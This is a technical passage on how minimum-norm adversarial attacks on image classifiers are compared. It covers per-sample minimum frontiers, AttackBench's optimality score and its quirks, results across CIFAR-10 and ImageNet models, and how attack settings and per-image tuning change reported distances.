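| Image 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Image 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Image 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Image 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Image 5 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Each attack supplies at least one entry in the last column, and that column's mean is lower than any single attack's. At a budget of 0.50, two of the five images survive both on the frontier and under FAB, while three survive under DDN and three under Carlini–Wagner. At 0.80, only Carlini–Wagner matches the frontier.

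Computing the frontier requires each attack's result on each image, because the attacks' robustness curves alone don't contain enough information. Suppose one attack returns 0.2 and 0.4 for two images, and another returns 0.4 and 0.2. Their robustness curves are identical and reach zero at 0.4, but the frontier reaches zero at 0.2.

### The procedure

Finding the smallest number in each row is trivial. Most of the work goes into making sure that the numbers are correct and comparable:

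1. Fix the model, the norm and a set of images with their correct labels, and use them for every attack.
2. Run each attack and keep the closest misclassified image that it produced at any point in the run.
3. Pass that image through the model again. Check that the answer is wrong and that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, then measure the distance to the original.
4. If an attack has no image that passes the check, record its distance as infinite. If the model already gets the unmodified image wrong, record zero for every attack.
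5. Keep the smallest distance for each image, and note which attack found it.

When different people run the attacks, they need a way to check that their results come from the same images. Researchers often test on a subset of a large dataset, which others can't reconstruct without knowing which images it contained. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues store each result under a SHA-512 hash of the image, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Matching hashes show that two distances belong to the same image, even if the attacks processed the images in a different order.

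AttackBench also handles the second step without changing any attack's code, by wrapping the model in a layer that counts queries and saves the closest adversarial example seen so far. Once an attack has used its 2,000 queries on an image, the layer returns the correct class and a gradient of zero for every further query. The attack can then finish without crashing, but it makes no further progress. Fixed-budget attacks get the same 2,000 queries, split over ten trial budgets in a search similar to the one described for APGD.

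The check in the third step matters more here than in an ordinary evaluation, because taking the minimum selects any distance that a faulty attack reports as too small. Distances that are too large are dropped wherever another attack did better. If an attack wrongly reported success at 0.05 on all five images, 0.05 would replace every value in the last column of the table, and the model would look far weaker than it is. Anyone who plans to save the images as ordinary files should check them after rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels, because rounding can undo a small perturbation.

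The Python library SecML-Torch has a class, `MinDistanceEnsemble`, that combines the outputs of several minimum-norm attacks. It reruns the model on each output and should return the closest misclassified image. The code published in SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.aggregators.ensemble* instead returns the clean images whatever the attacks found. It starts with a copy of the clean image as the best result so far, at distance zero, and replaces it only with something closer, which can't exist.

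Starting from an infinite distance would fix that fault, but the code would still compare each image's new distance with the norm of the whole batch of current perturbations. That norm is at least as large as any single image's, so a worse result could overwrite a better one. Users can avoid both problems by storing every attack's distances in a table like the one above and taking the minimum of each row themselves.

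An infinite distance in the fourth step means only that the attack gave no upper bound on the true distance, which is finite as long as the model gives a different answer for at least one valid image. Leaving failures out of the average instead would improve an attack's score when it fails on hard images. If FAB had failed on image 5, the hardest, its mean over the other four would be 0.54, the best in the table.

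### Earlier uses

Evaluators kept the smallest result per image well before anyone scored attacks against it. Schott, Rauber and colleagues did so in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) to test a new defence, a classifier that learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. They ran many attacks on each classifier they tested and kept the smallest result for each image.

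Schott and colleagues used a varied pool of attacks, which made it less likely that all of them would fail for the same reason. Some attacks followed the model's gradients, and others estimated the gradients numerically from its outputs. Transfer attacks computed a perturbation on a substitute model, then searched for the smallest multiple of it that fooled the target. Decision-based attacks used only the model's predicted class, so gradient masking could not affect them. Schott and colleagues also wrote an attack specifically for their own model.

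Schott and colleagues also shrank some perturbations after the attacks had finished. One version of their model rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. An attack might raise a pixel from 0.1 to 0.9, although raising it to 0.5 is enough to change the rounded value. They moved such pixels back to the threshold, or to their original value if the rounded value had not changed. The smaller perturbations still fooled the model, so they gave tighter bounds on the minimum perturbation size.

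In the same year, the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge made the per-sample minimum part of its rules. The competition set image classifiers against attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. For each image, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, take the smallest $\ell_2$ distance found by any of the five best attacks. A model's score is the median of these distances over all images, and a higher score is better.

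The attacks in the challenge had access only to the model's predicted class and could make at most 1,000 queries per image, so their minima were probably larger than the ones white-box attacks would have found. The organisers also reselected the five best attacks at intervals during the competition, so a model's score could change even if the model did not.

If an attack failed, the organisers recorded a uniform grey image as its result. For most images, the distance to the grey image is a valid but very loose upper bound on the minimum, because a model assigns the grey image to a single class, which makes it an adversarial example for every image of the other 199 classes. The exact distance has little influence on a median if the attack fails on fewer than half of the images, but it would affect a mean more. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the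 paper on the winning defence, reports mean distances for the top six entries and puts the defence's lead over the runner-up at 11.41%.

The challenge scored each attack by the median of its own distances over all images and the five best models, without using the per-sample minimum. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the runner-up in the targeted attack track, also explains this scoring. The score ranks attacks against each other, but it doesn't show how far any of them is from the best result known for each image.

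*A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) is a later example that uses only two attacks per norm. The researchers wanted a method for practitioners who rely on a standard software package, and they used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Its PGD attacks used their entire budget instead of stopping at the first misclassification, so the researchers wrote a loop that takes one small PGD step at a time and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input.

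For the second attack, they compared several candidates on 20 images and chose a different one for each norm:

- In $\ell_\infty$ they chose HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's answers. It was worse than the PGD loop on average but better on some images.
- In $\ell_2$ they chose Carlini–Wagner, which tended to find the smallest perturbations. It took about 40 times as long as the PGD loop, which still won on some images.
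- In $\ell_1$ they chose EAD, which won on almost every image.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, Siedel and colleagues kept the smaller of the two distances for each image and reported the mean. The mean $\ell_\infty$ distance was 0.0052 for their standard model and 0.0102, about twice as much, for a second model trained with random noise and other image alterations. A fixed-budget test at 8/255, or about 0.031, hardly separates the two models, giving robust accuracies of 0% and 1.4%, because nearly all the images have minimal distances well below that budget.

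On a third model, trained on adversarial examples, both attacks failed on 4% of the images. Siedel and colleagues assigned each of these images the largest distance found for any other image. This keeps the mean finite, but the true distances could be larger or smaller. The published mean of 1.78 in $\ell_2$ for this model therefore depends partly on the distances assigned to about 20 images.

They also used the minima to test CLEVER, a method that estimates a lower bound on the adversarial distance from random samples around the image. The smallest distance found by any attack is an upper bound on the adversarial distance, so a CLEVER estimate above it must be wrong. In $\ell_\infty$, on the model trained with noise, 54% of the estimates were above it. More may have been wrong, since an attack that found smaller distances could expose further errors.

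### From distances to a score

Researchers usually summarise a minimum-norm attack by its mean or median distance. In the invented example, FAB has the best median, 0.50, but Carlini–Wagner has the best mean, 0.65. The median depends only on the middle of the ranking, so FAB's result on image 5 could be 200 instead of 2.00 without changing it. The mean depends heavily on that one result, and a single infinite distance makes it infinite. The success rate at a fixed budget has the drawback, described earlier, of depending on the budget chosen. Cinà and colleagues object that none of these figures measures how close an attack comes to the best possible result.

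The optimality score in AttackBench compares the attack's whole robustness curve with the frontier. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest per-sample minimum, which is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. In the example, $\varepsilon_0 = 1.10$. Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve of attack $a$ from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A_\star$ the area under the frontier over the same range. The score is

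$$s_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_\star},$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the model's accuracy on unmodified images. (The published AttackBench formula has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ in this place, which would be zero on the frontier. The text around it makes clear that clean accuracy is meant, and Scionis and colleagues write $\rho(0)$.)

$\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area of a box whose height is the clean accuracy, $\rho(0)$, and whose width is that of the frontier, $\varepsilon_0$. An attack scores 0 if it never succeeds below $\varepsilon_0$, because its curve then follows the top of the box, and 1 if it finds the per-sample minimum for every image, because its curve is then the frontier. AttackBench calls this score local optimality, and Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index.

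One can compute the score without drawing any curves. A single image with distance $d_a(x)$ counts as a survivor at every budget below $d_a(x)$ and at none from there on. Its contribution to the curve is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the area it adds between 0 and $\varepsilon_0$ is

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \mathbb{I}\,[\,d_a(x) > \varepsilon\,]\, d\varepsilon = \min(d_a(x), \varepsilon_0).$$

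The curve is the average of these contributions over all images, so the area under it, $A_a$, is the average of $\min(d_a(x), \varepsilon_0)$, the attack's distance capped at $\varepsilon_0$.

The box has a similar form. Each correctly classified image adds $\varepsilon_0$ to it, and each misclassified image adds nothing. Misclassified images have distance zero, so they add nothing to the area under the curve either and drop out altogether. The number of images cancels, which leaves

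$$s_a = \frac{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0 - \min(d_a(x), \varepsilon_0)\big)}{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0 - d^\star(x)\big)},$$

with both sums running over the correctly classified images. Subtracting the score from 1 gives the attack's shortfall,

$$1 - s_a = \frac{\sum_x \big(\min(d_a(x), \varepsilon_0) - d^\star(x)\big)}{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0 - d^\star(x)\big)}.$$

The numerator is the total distance by which the attack exceeds the per-sample minimum, again counting nothing beyond $\varepsilon_0$.

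In the example, the denominator of the score is $0.70 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.80 + 0 = 2.40$. DDN's numerator is $0.70 + 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.80 + 0 = 2.25$, so its score is $2.25/2.40 = 0.9375$. The numerators for FAB, $0.65 + 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0$, and Carlini–Wagner, $0.68 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.77 + 0$, are also 2.25, so all three attacks score 0.9375.

AttackBench then averages an attack's scores over several models, weighting each model equally, to get the attack's global score. When someone submits a new attack, Cinà and colleagues update the minima and recompute every attack's scores from stored results, so they don't have to run the older attacks again.

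### How to read a score

The three attacks have equal scores in the example, but they do best on different images. DDN finds the smallest distance on images 1 and 4, FAB on image 2, and Carlini–Wagner on images 3 and 5. DDN overshoots the minimum by 0.05 on image 2 and 0.10 on image 3. FAB overshoots by 0.05 on each of images 1, 3 and 4, and Carlini–Wagner by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03 on images 1, 2 and 4. Each attack's errors add up to 0.15. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that any one attack would do, and miss the gain from running all three together.

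FAB's distance of 2.00 on image 5 doesn't affect its score. The per-sample minimum for that image is $\varepsilon_0$, so every attack gets zero there. FAB would still score 0.9375 if it had failed on the image completely. This makes infinite distances easy to handle, but it means that the hardest image never affects any attack's score.

How much a failure lowers the score depends on the image. Failing on image 4, the easiest, would lower it by up to $0.80/2.40$, or one third, while failing on image 3 would lower it by at most one eighth. An attack that works on easy images but fails on robust ones can therefore have a high score. Because the score adds up absolute distances, an overshoot of 0.05 has the same effect on an image with a minimum of 0.10, where it is a 50% error, as on an image with a minimum of 1.00.

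The hardest image also affects the score by setting $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose all three attacks had returned 5.00 for image 5. The denominator would grow from 2.40 to 18.00, while the errors on the other four images would still add up to 0.15 for each attack. Every score would rise to about 0.992. The attacks would disagree on the first four images as much as before, but each score's shortfall from 1 would be 7.5 times smaller.

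A single image can also change the ranking. If we add a sixth image to the table, and all three attacks find 5.00 for it, $\varepsilon_0$ becomes 5.00 and FAB's overshoot on image 5 counts in full. Carlini–Wagner then scores 0.993, DDN 0.989 and FAB 0.952, although the attacks agree on the image that broke the tie. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\varepsilon_0$, and a difference between scores on two models may come from one unusually robust image.

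Counting how often each attack finds the smallest distance shows the disagreement, but the count alone can exaggerate it. On image 1, DDN beats Carlini–Wagner by only 0.02. If one attack won on every image by 0.001, its rivals would have a count of zero. It therefore helps to also report how far each attack overshoots, for instance as the median ratio of its distance to the per-sample minimum. In the example, the median overshoot is 5% for Carlini–Wagner, 9% for DDN and 12.5% for FAB.

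The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. If we remove Carlini–Wagner from the example, the minimum becomes 0.85 for image 3 and 1.20 for image 5. DDN and FAB then both score 0.964 instead of 0.9375, even though their own results are unchanged. An attack that is alone in the pool scores 1 by definition.

Adding a stronger attack has the opposite effect. If a fourth attack halved the per-sample minimum on all five images, the frontier would end at 0.55, DDN's score would fall to 0.33, and the other two attacks' scores would fall from 0.9375 to 0.29. The earlier scores could not show that distances half as large existed. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the pool did better on any image that counts, but even the smallest distances in the pool may be far above the minimal adversarial distance.

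A large and varied pool makes this less likely, and AttackBench builds its frontier from more than 100 implementations. But building such a frontier takes far more computation than running any single attack scored against it. If 100 implementations each use 2,000 queries on an image, the minimum is the best result of 200,000 queries. Part of an attack's shortfall may therefore come from comparing one run with the best of 100, and additional restarts might have closed some of the gap.

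## Does any single attack come out best on every model?

In the AttackBench results, σ-zero has the highest $\ell_0$ score on all five CIFAR-10 models, but no implementation leads on every model in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$. The scores also show that every attack, including σ-zero, missed the smallest known perturbation on some images, but not how many images.

### The benchmark and its rankings

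Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks, most of them in several versions. They took the original authors' code where it was available, plus the versions in six public attack libraries. Counting each version once per norm gives 102 implementations: 6 in $\ell_0$, 21 in $\ell_1$, 42 in $\ell_2$ and 33 in $\ell_\infty$. All of them ran on five CIFAR-10 models, over the whole test set:

- an undefended network;
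- a certified model, trained so that one can prove for some images that no small perturbation changes the answer;
- a confidence-calibrated model, which learned from adversarial examples to be less confident about them;
- a k-winners-take-all model, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and thereby makes its gradients unreliable;
- a diffusion-trained model, adversarially trained with extra images from an image generator.

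ImageNet needs more computation per image, so Cinà and colleagues dropped some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. They ran the other 35 on 5,000 images and four models, one undefended and three adversarially trained. These 140 runs and the 510 on CIFAR-10 total 650, but the paper reports 815 experiments.

Every implementation had the budget of 2,000 queries per image described earlier, and all except Carlini–Wagner ran with their default settings. Carlini–Wagner's repeated descents normally need far more queries, but Cinà and colleagues fitted its entire search into the budget, so its scores don't reflect a full-length run. All attacks ran untargeted except a version of APGD, here called targeted APGD, that aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

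The table gives the highest global scores as percentages, so 100 would mean matching the frontier on every model.

| Norm | CIFAR-10: highest | CIFAR-10: next | ImageNet: highest | ImageNet: next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero 98.4 | FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8 | FMN 87.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD 93.2 | APGD 90.9 | APGD 98.0 | PDPGD 97.3 |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN and APGD 92.9 | Targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6 | Targeted APGD 98.1 |
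| $\ell_\infty$ | Targeted APGD 97.6 | APGD 97.5 | Targeted APGD 99.2 | PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

No attack scores 100 in any norm, which Cinà and colleagues take as a reason to combine attacks. Most of the leading scores are higher on ImageNet, but that doesn't mean attacks come closer to the true minimum there. The ImageNet frontier comes from about a third as many implementations, and a high score is easier to get in a smaller pool. Also, none of the four ImageNet models uses an unusual defence like k-winners-take-all.

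Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so that its original size doesn't determine the length of a step. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size, and few of the leaders use momentum or the Adam optimiser. Cinà and colleagues compared complete attacks and did not switch these features on and off one at a time, so their results don't establish how much each feature contributes.

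A slightly higher score can take much longer to reach. In $\ell_1$ on ImageNet, APGD scores 0.7 points higher than PDPGD but takes about three times as long (1,086 seconds against 339). The fastest $\ell_0$ attack on CIFAR-10, VFGA, stops as soon as it succeeds and needs about 400 queries per image. It scores 80.2 on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it finds an adversarial example for only 64% of the images.

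Some of the people who created the benchmark also developed some of its top attacks. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio co-wrote the σ-zero paper, and Rony is first author on the DDN and ALMA papers. The scores follow from a fixed formula and the code is public, which limits how much this could matter, but the same group also chose the models and the query budget.

These rankings are from the 2025 paper. Cinà and colleagues also run a public leaderboard, which they intend to update continuously. *AttackBenchLib*, a newer Python version of the benchmark by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, includes SuperDeepFool, an attack the paper did not test. Adding an attack can change the scores of older ones, so the leaderboard's rankings may no longer match the paper's.

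### How the leader changes from model to model

An average can hide large differences between models. In the extended version of the AttackBench paper, Cinà and colleagues give every implementation's score on each CIFAR-10 model. The next table shows the $\ell_2$ scores for four attacks. All four are from AdvLib, because versions from different libraries can score very differently. The DDN column is for a version without quantisation, so it doesn't round pixels to whole brightness levels.

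| Model | DDN | FMN | ALMA | Carlini–Wagner | Highest score of any implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 98.9 (targeted APGD, ALMA) |
| Certified | 88.7 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 58.2 | 88.7 (DDN) |
| Confidence-calibrated | 98.0 | 93.7 | 62.5 | 81.3 | 98.0 (DDN) |
| k-winners-take-all | 83.2 | 81.2 | 37.6 | 79.0 | 95.8 (APGD) |
| Diffusion-trained | 96.6 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.4 (ALMA) |
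| Average | 92.9 | 90.8 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 96.0 |

ALMA's performance varies the most from model to model. It is the strongest single attack on the diffusion-trained model, the most conventional of the four defended models, and ties for the lead on the undefended one. But its average of 76.0 keeps it out of the top five, so someone choosing an attack by its global score would miss it. ALMA found an adversarial example for every image on all five models, so its low scores come from perturbations that were too large, though the tables don't show why they were.

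DDN and APGD have the same average score but differ most on two models. The original APGD code scores 81.1 on the certified model, 7.6 points below DDN, and 92.8 on the k-winners-take-all model, 9.6 points above it. On the other three models, the two are within 1.4 points of each other. The AdvLib version of FAB scores between 86 and 97 on four of the models but only 1.2 on the k-winners-take-all model, because that model's gradients are misleading.

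The published scores may be too high for attacks that often fail. One library's version of APGD made a single forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it can't have searched for adversarial examples. Its recorded success rate of 5.2% on the undefended model must be the share of unmodified images that the model misclassifies. The formula in the previous section gives such an attack a score of zero, but the table lists 66.2. DDN, FMN and ALMA succeeded on at least 98% of images on every model, so any such error should hardly affect them. It could affect Carlini–Wagner more, because that attack failed on 12% of the images on the certified model and 5% on the k-winners-take-all model.

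No attack leads on every model in the $\ell_1$ results either. PDPGD has the best average because it never scores below 90, while ALMA's scores range from 17 to 97. But PDPGD is the sole leader only on the certified model, where it scores 91 and the next attack scores 83. On the diffusion-trained model, it ties with two versions of APGD at 97. FMN and ALMA share the lead on the undefended model, FMN leads on the confidence-calibrated one, and targeted APGD leads on k-winners-take-all.

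In $\ell_\infty$, a version of APGD scores highest on all five models. The targeted version is best on the undefended and diffusion-trained models, with 99.5 and 99.8, and the untargeted version is best on the other three. Whether one attack is best on every model in $\ell_\infty$ therefore depends on whether the two versions count as one attack. They share an algorithm but use different losses and target classes, and an evaluator who wanted the best result on all five models would have to run both.

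σ-zero is the only attack that comes out best on every model under a single name. Its $\ell_0$ scores on the five models range from 96.7 to 99.8, and it leads the next attack by 4 to 21 points. On ImageNet it averages 99.8 over four models, so it must score at least 99 on each. But σ-zero had less competition than DDN or APGD, because the $\ell_0$ pool has only six implementations of five algorithms, against 42 implementations in $\ell_2$.

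*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, also supports this conclusion with a different set of attacks. It split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts: four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient (called saliency maps), three norms, four optimisers and two optional features. The optional features are a random starting point and a change of variables like the one Carlini and Wagner use to keep pixels valid. Combining the parts in every way gives $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$ attacks, of which 568 were new. The study tested them on seven datasets, against models with and without adversarial training, and judged each attack partly by its computing time.

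Sheatsley and colleagues found that an attack's performance depended heavily on the dataset, on whether the model was adversarially trained, and on how they measured the attack's budget. The benefit of a single part, such as a particular loss, also varied with these conditions and with the other parts of the attack. They compared attacks against the most successful attack at each budget, which is a looser standard than the attack frontier, where the smallest distance is taken for each image. Their comparison can show that the best attack changes with the setting, but not whether different attacks do best on different images for the same model.

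### How often does each attack win?

In the CIFAR-10 tables, no implementation scores 100 on any model in any norm. A score below 100 means that another implementation found a smaller distance for at least one image, so each of these frontiers combines results from at least two implementations. These could be versions of the same attack, since the pool contains several versions of DDN, FMN and others. But the pool has only one version of σ-zero, the leader in $\ell_0$, so a different algorithm must have found a smaller distance than σ-zero for at least one image.

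The averages in the last table also indicate how much the choice of attack matters from image to image. DDN averages 92.9. An evaluator who knew the best implementation for each of the five models, and ran only that one, would average 96.0, which closes less than half of DDN's gap to the frontier. The remaining 4 points can come only from using different implementations for different images on the same model.

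The number of images behind such a gap is much less certain. DDN falls 11.3 points short of the frontier on the certified model. An image adds the most to this shortfall when the attack finds no adversarial example for it, so DDN must have missed the smallest perturbation on roughly a tenth of the correctly classified images or more. This estimate assumes that most per-sample minima are small compared with $\varepsilon_0$, the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The number could be as high as all of the correctly classified images, if DDN missed the smallest perturbation by a modest amount on each.

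An attack with a high score doesn't necessarily find the smallest distance more often than one with a low score. On the confidence-calibrated model, DDN scores 98.0 and ALMA 62.5. With these scores, ALMA could still have found the smallest distance on more than half of the images and done very badly on the rest, while DDN came a close second on every image. The scores are also consistent with ALMA never finding the smallest distance.

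Settling this requires a count of wins per image, which Cinà and colleagues don't publish. AttackBench saves every implementation's distance for each image in a readable file, so someone with all the files could count the wins.

Scionis and colleagues don't report win counts either, but they expect no individual attack to come equally close to the frontier on all samples and models, and their experiments indirectly support this. They built sets of attacks with a procedure that gives an attack queries only if this raises the average score over 17 models. The score can rise only if the attack improves on the smallest distance found so far for some image. With 12,000 queries, the procedure chose at least three different algorithms in every norm. In $\ell_0$ it gave most of the queries to σ-zero but some to PDPGD and FMN, so even σ-zero with several restarts left room for improvement.

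Attacks in a pool do not always win comparable shares, and how evenly the wins are spread may also differ a good deal between norms. In the small comparison by Siedel and colleagues, EAD won almost everywhere in $\ell_1$, while Carlini–Wagner and the PGD loop shared the wins in $\ell_2$.

### How much the choice matters on ordinary robust models

One can also read the AttackBench results as showing broad agreement. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues conclude that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently outperform the other attacks on both datasets. If so, which attack leads on a given model might matter little in practice, as long as the evaluator picks one of these four.

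The results on conventional models support this view. On the diffusion-trained model, the ten best $\ell_2$ implementations score between 96.0 and 98.4. On the undefended model, the ten best are within 1.5 points of each other. On ImageNet, where three of the four models are adversarially trained, the top five attacks average between 95.9 and 98.6 in $\ell_2$ and between 97.0 and 99.2 in $\ell_\infty$. With gaps this small, the order of the leaders could depend on random starting points or on which images are in the test set. Most of the large differences come from the certified, confidence-calibrated and k-winners-take-all models, which are not typical of today's defences.

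The four attacks listed are mostly specialized, however, so an evaluator has to know which one suits the norm in question. σ-zero works only in $\ell_0$ and DDN only in $\ell_2$. PDPGD works in all four norms but does well in only two of them. In $\ell_2$ it scores 68.5 on the diffusion-trained model, almost 30 points behind ALMA, and its average in $\ell_0$ is 39.3.

A gap of a few points can also mean a noticeable difference in distance. Suppose that the per-sample minima on some model average 1.0 and the most robust image has a minimum of 4.0. The score then measures overshoot against an average of $4.0 - 1.0 = 3.0$ per image. An attack that scores 98 therefore exceeds the minimum by an average of $0.02 \times 3.0 = 0.06$, which is 6% of the average minimum even though the score is only 2 points below 100.

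Any of the leading attacks for a given norm will probably produce a similar robustness curve on a conventionally trained robust model. This assumption is less reliable for a new defence, which may behave like the diffusion-trained model, where DDN comes within 2 points of the leading attack, or like k-winners-take-all, where DDN trails by almost 13.

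## How much do settings and defaults change the distance an attack reports?

The AttackBench rankings compare all attacks except Carlini–Wagner at their default settings. Changing one attack's settings can alter its distances more than switching to a different attack. On a CIFAR-10 model trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Pintor and colleagues lowered the median $\ell_2$ distance of the Brendel–Bethge attack from 0.86 to 0.63 by choosing its settings and starting point separately for each image. When they did the same for five attacks, the medians were all between 0.61 and 0.67.

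### Which settings matter

The number of steps matters most on models where the search converges slowly. Pintor and colleagues counted the forward passes each attack needed to bring its median distance within 10% of the value it reached after 1,000 passes. On the CIFAR-10 model, DDN needed 13 and Carlini–Wagner needed 67. On an MNIST model trained in the same way, DDN needed 136 and Carlini–Wagner needed 799, so Carlini–Wagner may still have been improving at 1,000 passes.

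Default step counts differ widely. In Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, DDN and FMN take 100 steps, while Carlini–Wagner makes nine descents of up to 10,000 steps each. With default settings, Carlini–Wagner may therefore take 900 times as many steps as either of the others. AttackBench prevents this by limiting queries. Foolbox's DDN took about 1,000 steps in AttackBench, so Cinà and colleagues must have raised its step count to fill the budget and left its other settings at their defaults. The FMN wrapper in SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_fmn* has no default for the number of steps or the largest step size.

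The appropriate step size depends on the norm. FMN scales each gradient to a chosen $\ell_2$ length before adding it. A step of length 1, spread evenly over the 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, or less than five brightness levels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial steps of 10, 100 and 1,000 in $\ell_\infty$, but only 1, 5 and 10 in the other norms. Foolbox uses a default of 1 for all four norms.

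The loss determines the direction of each step. Besides cross-entropy and the logit difference $L$, many attacks use the difference of logits ratio (DLR), as ALMA does. The DLR is $L$ divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Because it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, one step size is more likely to suit different models.

Restarting an attack from other starting points can find better local optima, but under a query limit, more restarts leave fewer steps for each run. At two queries per step, a limit of 2,000 queries allows one run of 1,000 steps or five runs of 200. Five short runs are probably better if the attack gets close to its final distance on that model within 30 steps, but if it needs 800, all five will stop before they get that close.

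Carlini–Wagner has to share its steps between several descents, one for each trial value of the weight $c$. The search in Foolbox starts at $c = 0.001$, while the best weights that Rony and colleagues found on MNIST went up to $2^5 = 32$. Suppose the search multiplies $c$ by ten after each failure. On an image that needs a weight of 32, it fails at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and succeeds at 100. Six of the nine descents are then gone before the search can begin to narrow down the weight. Nine equal descents within the AttackBench budget would also have only about 110 steps each. (Cinà and colleagues don't say how they divided the steps.)

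### Settings for a whole dataset or for each image

Pintor and colleagues ran each attack in their comparison 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points. For Carlini–Wagner, for example, they combined four initial weights with four step sizes. They used these runs to tune each attack in two ways. In dataset-level tuning, they chose the configuration that worked best overall and used it for all images. In sample-level tuning, they kept the best run for each image.

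Sample-level tuning is already a per-sample minimum, taken over a pool that contains several configurations of one attack. If $d_h(x)$ is the distance that configuration $h$ finds for image $x$, the two medians are related by

$$\operatorname{median}_x \, \min_h d_h(x) \ \le\ \min_h \, \operatorname{median}_x d_h(x).$$

Suppose one configuration finds distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for three images, and another finds 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5. Dataset-level tuning picks the second configuration because its median is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the first. Sample-level tuning takes the smallest distance for each image, which gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with a median of 0.3. The sample-level median is never larger than the dataset-level one, and the difference between them shows how much an attack gains from several tries per image.

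The next table gives the median $\ell_2$ distances for the two models above, from untargeted attacks with 1,000 forward passes per run.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, dataset-level | CIFAR-10, sample-level | MNIST, dataset-level | MNIST, sample-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 0.66 | 0.64 | 2.01 | 1.71 |
| FMN | 0.67 | 0.61 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| FAB | 0.77 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.86 | 0.67 | 5.15 | 4.22 |
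| Brendel–Bethge | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.82 | 1.34 |

On the CIFAR-10 model, sample-level tuning lowers DDN's median by only 3% but Brendel–Bethge's by 27%. Using the same settings for every image therefore makes little difference to DDN's median. The effect of tuning can be much larger in the sparse norms. In $\ell_0$ on the same model, switching from dataset-level to sample-level tuning lowers the median number of changed entries from 28 to 8 for Brendel–Bethge and from 11 to 8 for FMN.

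Part of Brendel–Bethge's improvement may come from a lucky starting image rather than better settings, because its 12 runs combined four trust-region sizes with three random starting images. Sample-level tuning also multiplies the computation by the number of runs, which is why Pintor and colleagues call it less practical.

### HO-FMN: searching for good settings automatically

A practical alternative is to tune an attack once for each model and then use the same settings on every image. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *HO-FMN*, do this for FMN in $\ell_\infty$. They turn three fixed parts of the attack into choices:

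- The loss can be cross-entropy, the logit difference or the DLR.
- The optimiser can be plain gradient descent, Adam or AdaMax, a variant of Adam.
- With gradient descent, the step size can follow the usual cosine curve or drop whenever the loss stops improving. Adam and AdaMax adjust their own steps, so they run without a schedule.

This gives four combinations of optimiser and schedule for each of three losses, or 12 configurations. Each has numerical settings, such as the initial step size and the momentum. Trying every combination of values would take too long, so Mura and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation. For each configuration, they first run the attack with eight spread-out sets of values and record the median distance each time. A regression model then predicts the median for untried values, with the uncertainty of each prediction. The next trial uses the values with the largest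 expected improvement, and its result updates the model. This repeats for up to 32 trials.

Mura and colleagues tested the method on 12 robust models from RobustBench, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They used separate images for tuning and testing. In their timing test, one trial of 200 steps on 128 images took about 7.5 seconds, and a full search of 32 trials took 263 seconds. At that rate, searching all 12 configurations takes a little under an hour per model.

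Tuned FMN found smaller perturbations than FMN with its original loss and fixed settings. Mura and colleagues also compared it with APGD at the usual budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, using whichever of two APGD versions gave the lower robust accuracy. Tuned FMN did better on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. It produced a complete robustness curve in about 5 seconds, excluding tuning time, while APGD took about 20 seconds with a five-step binary search over budgets.

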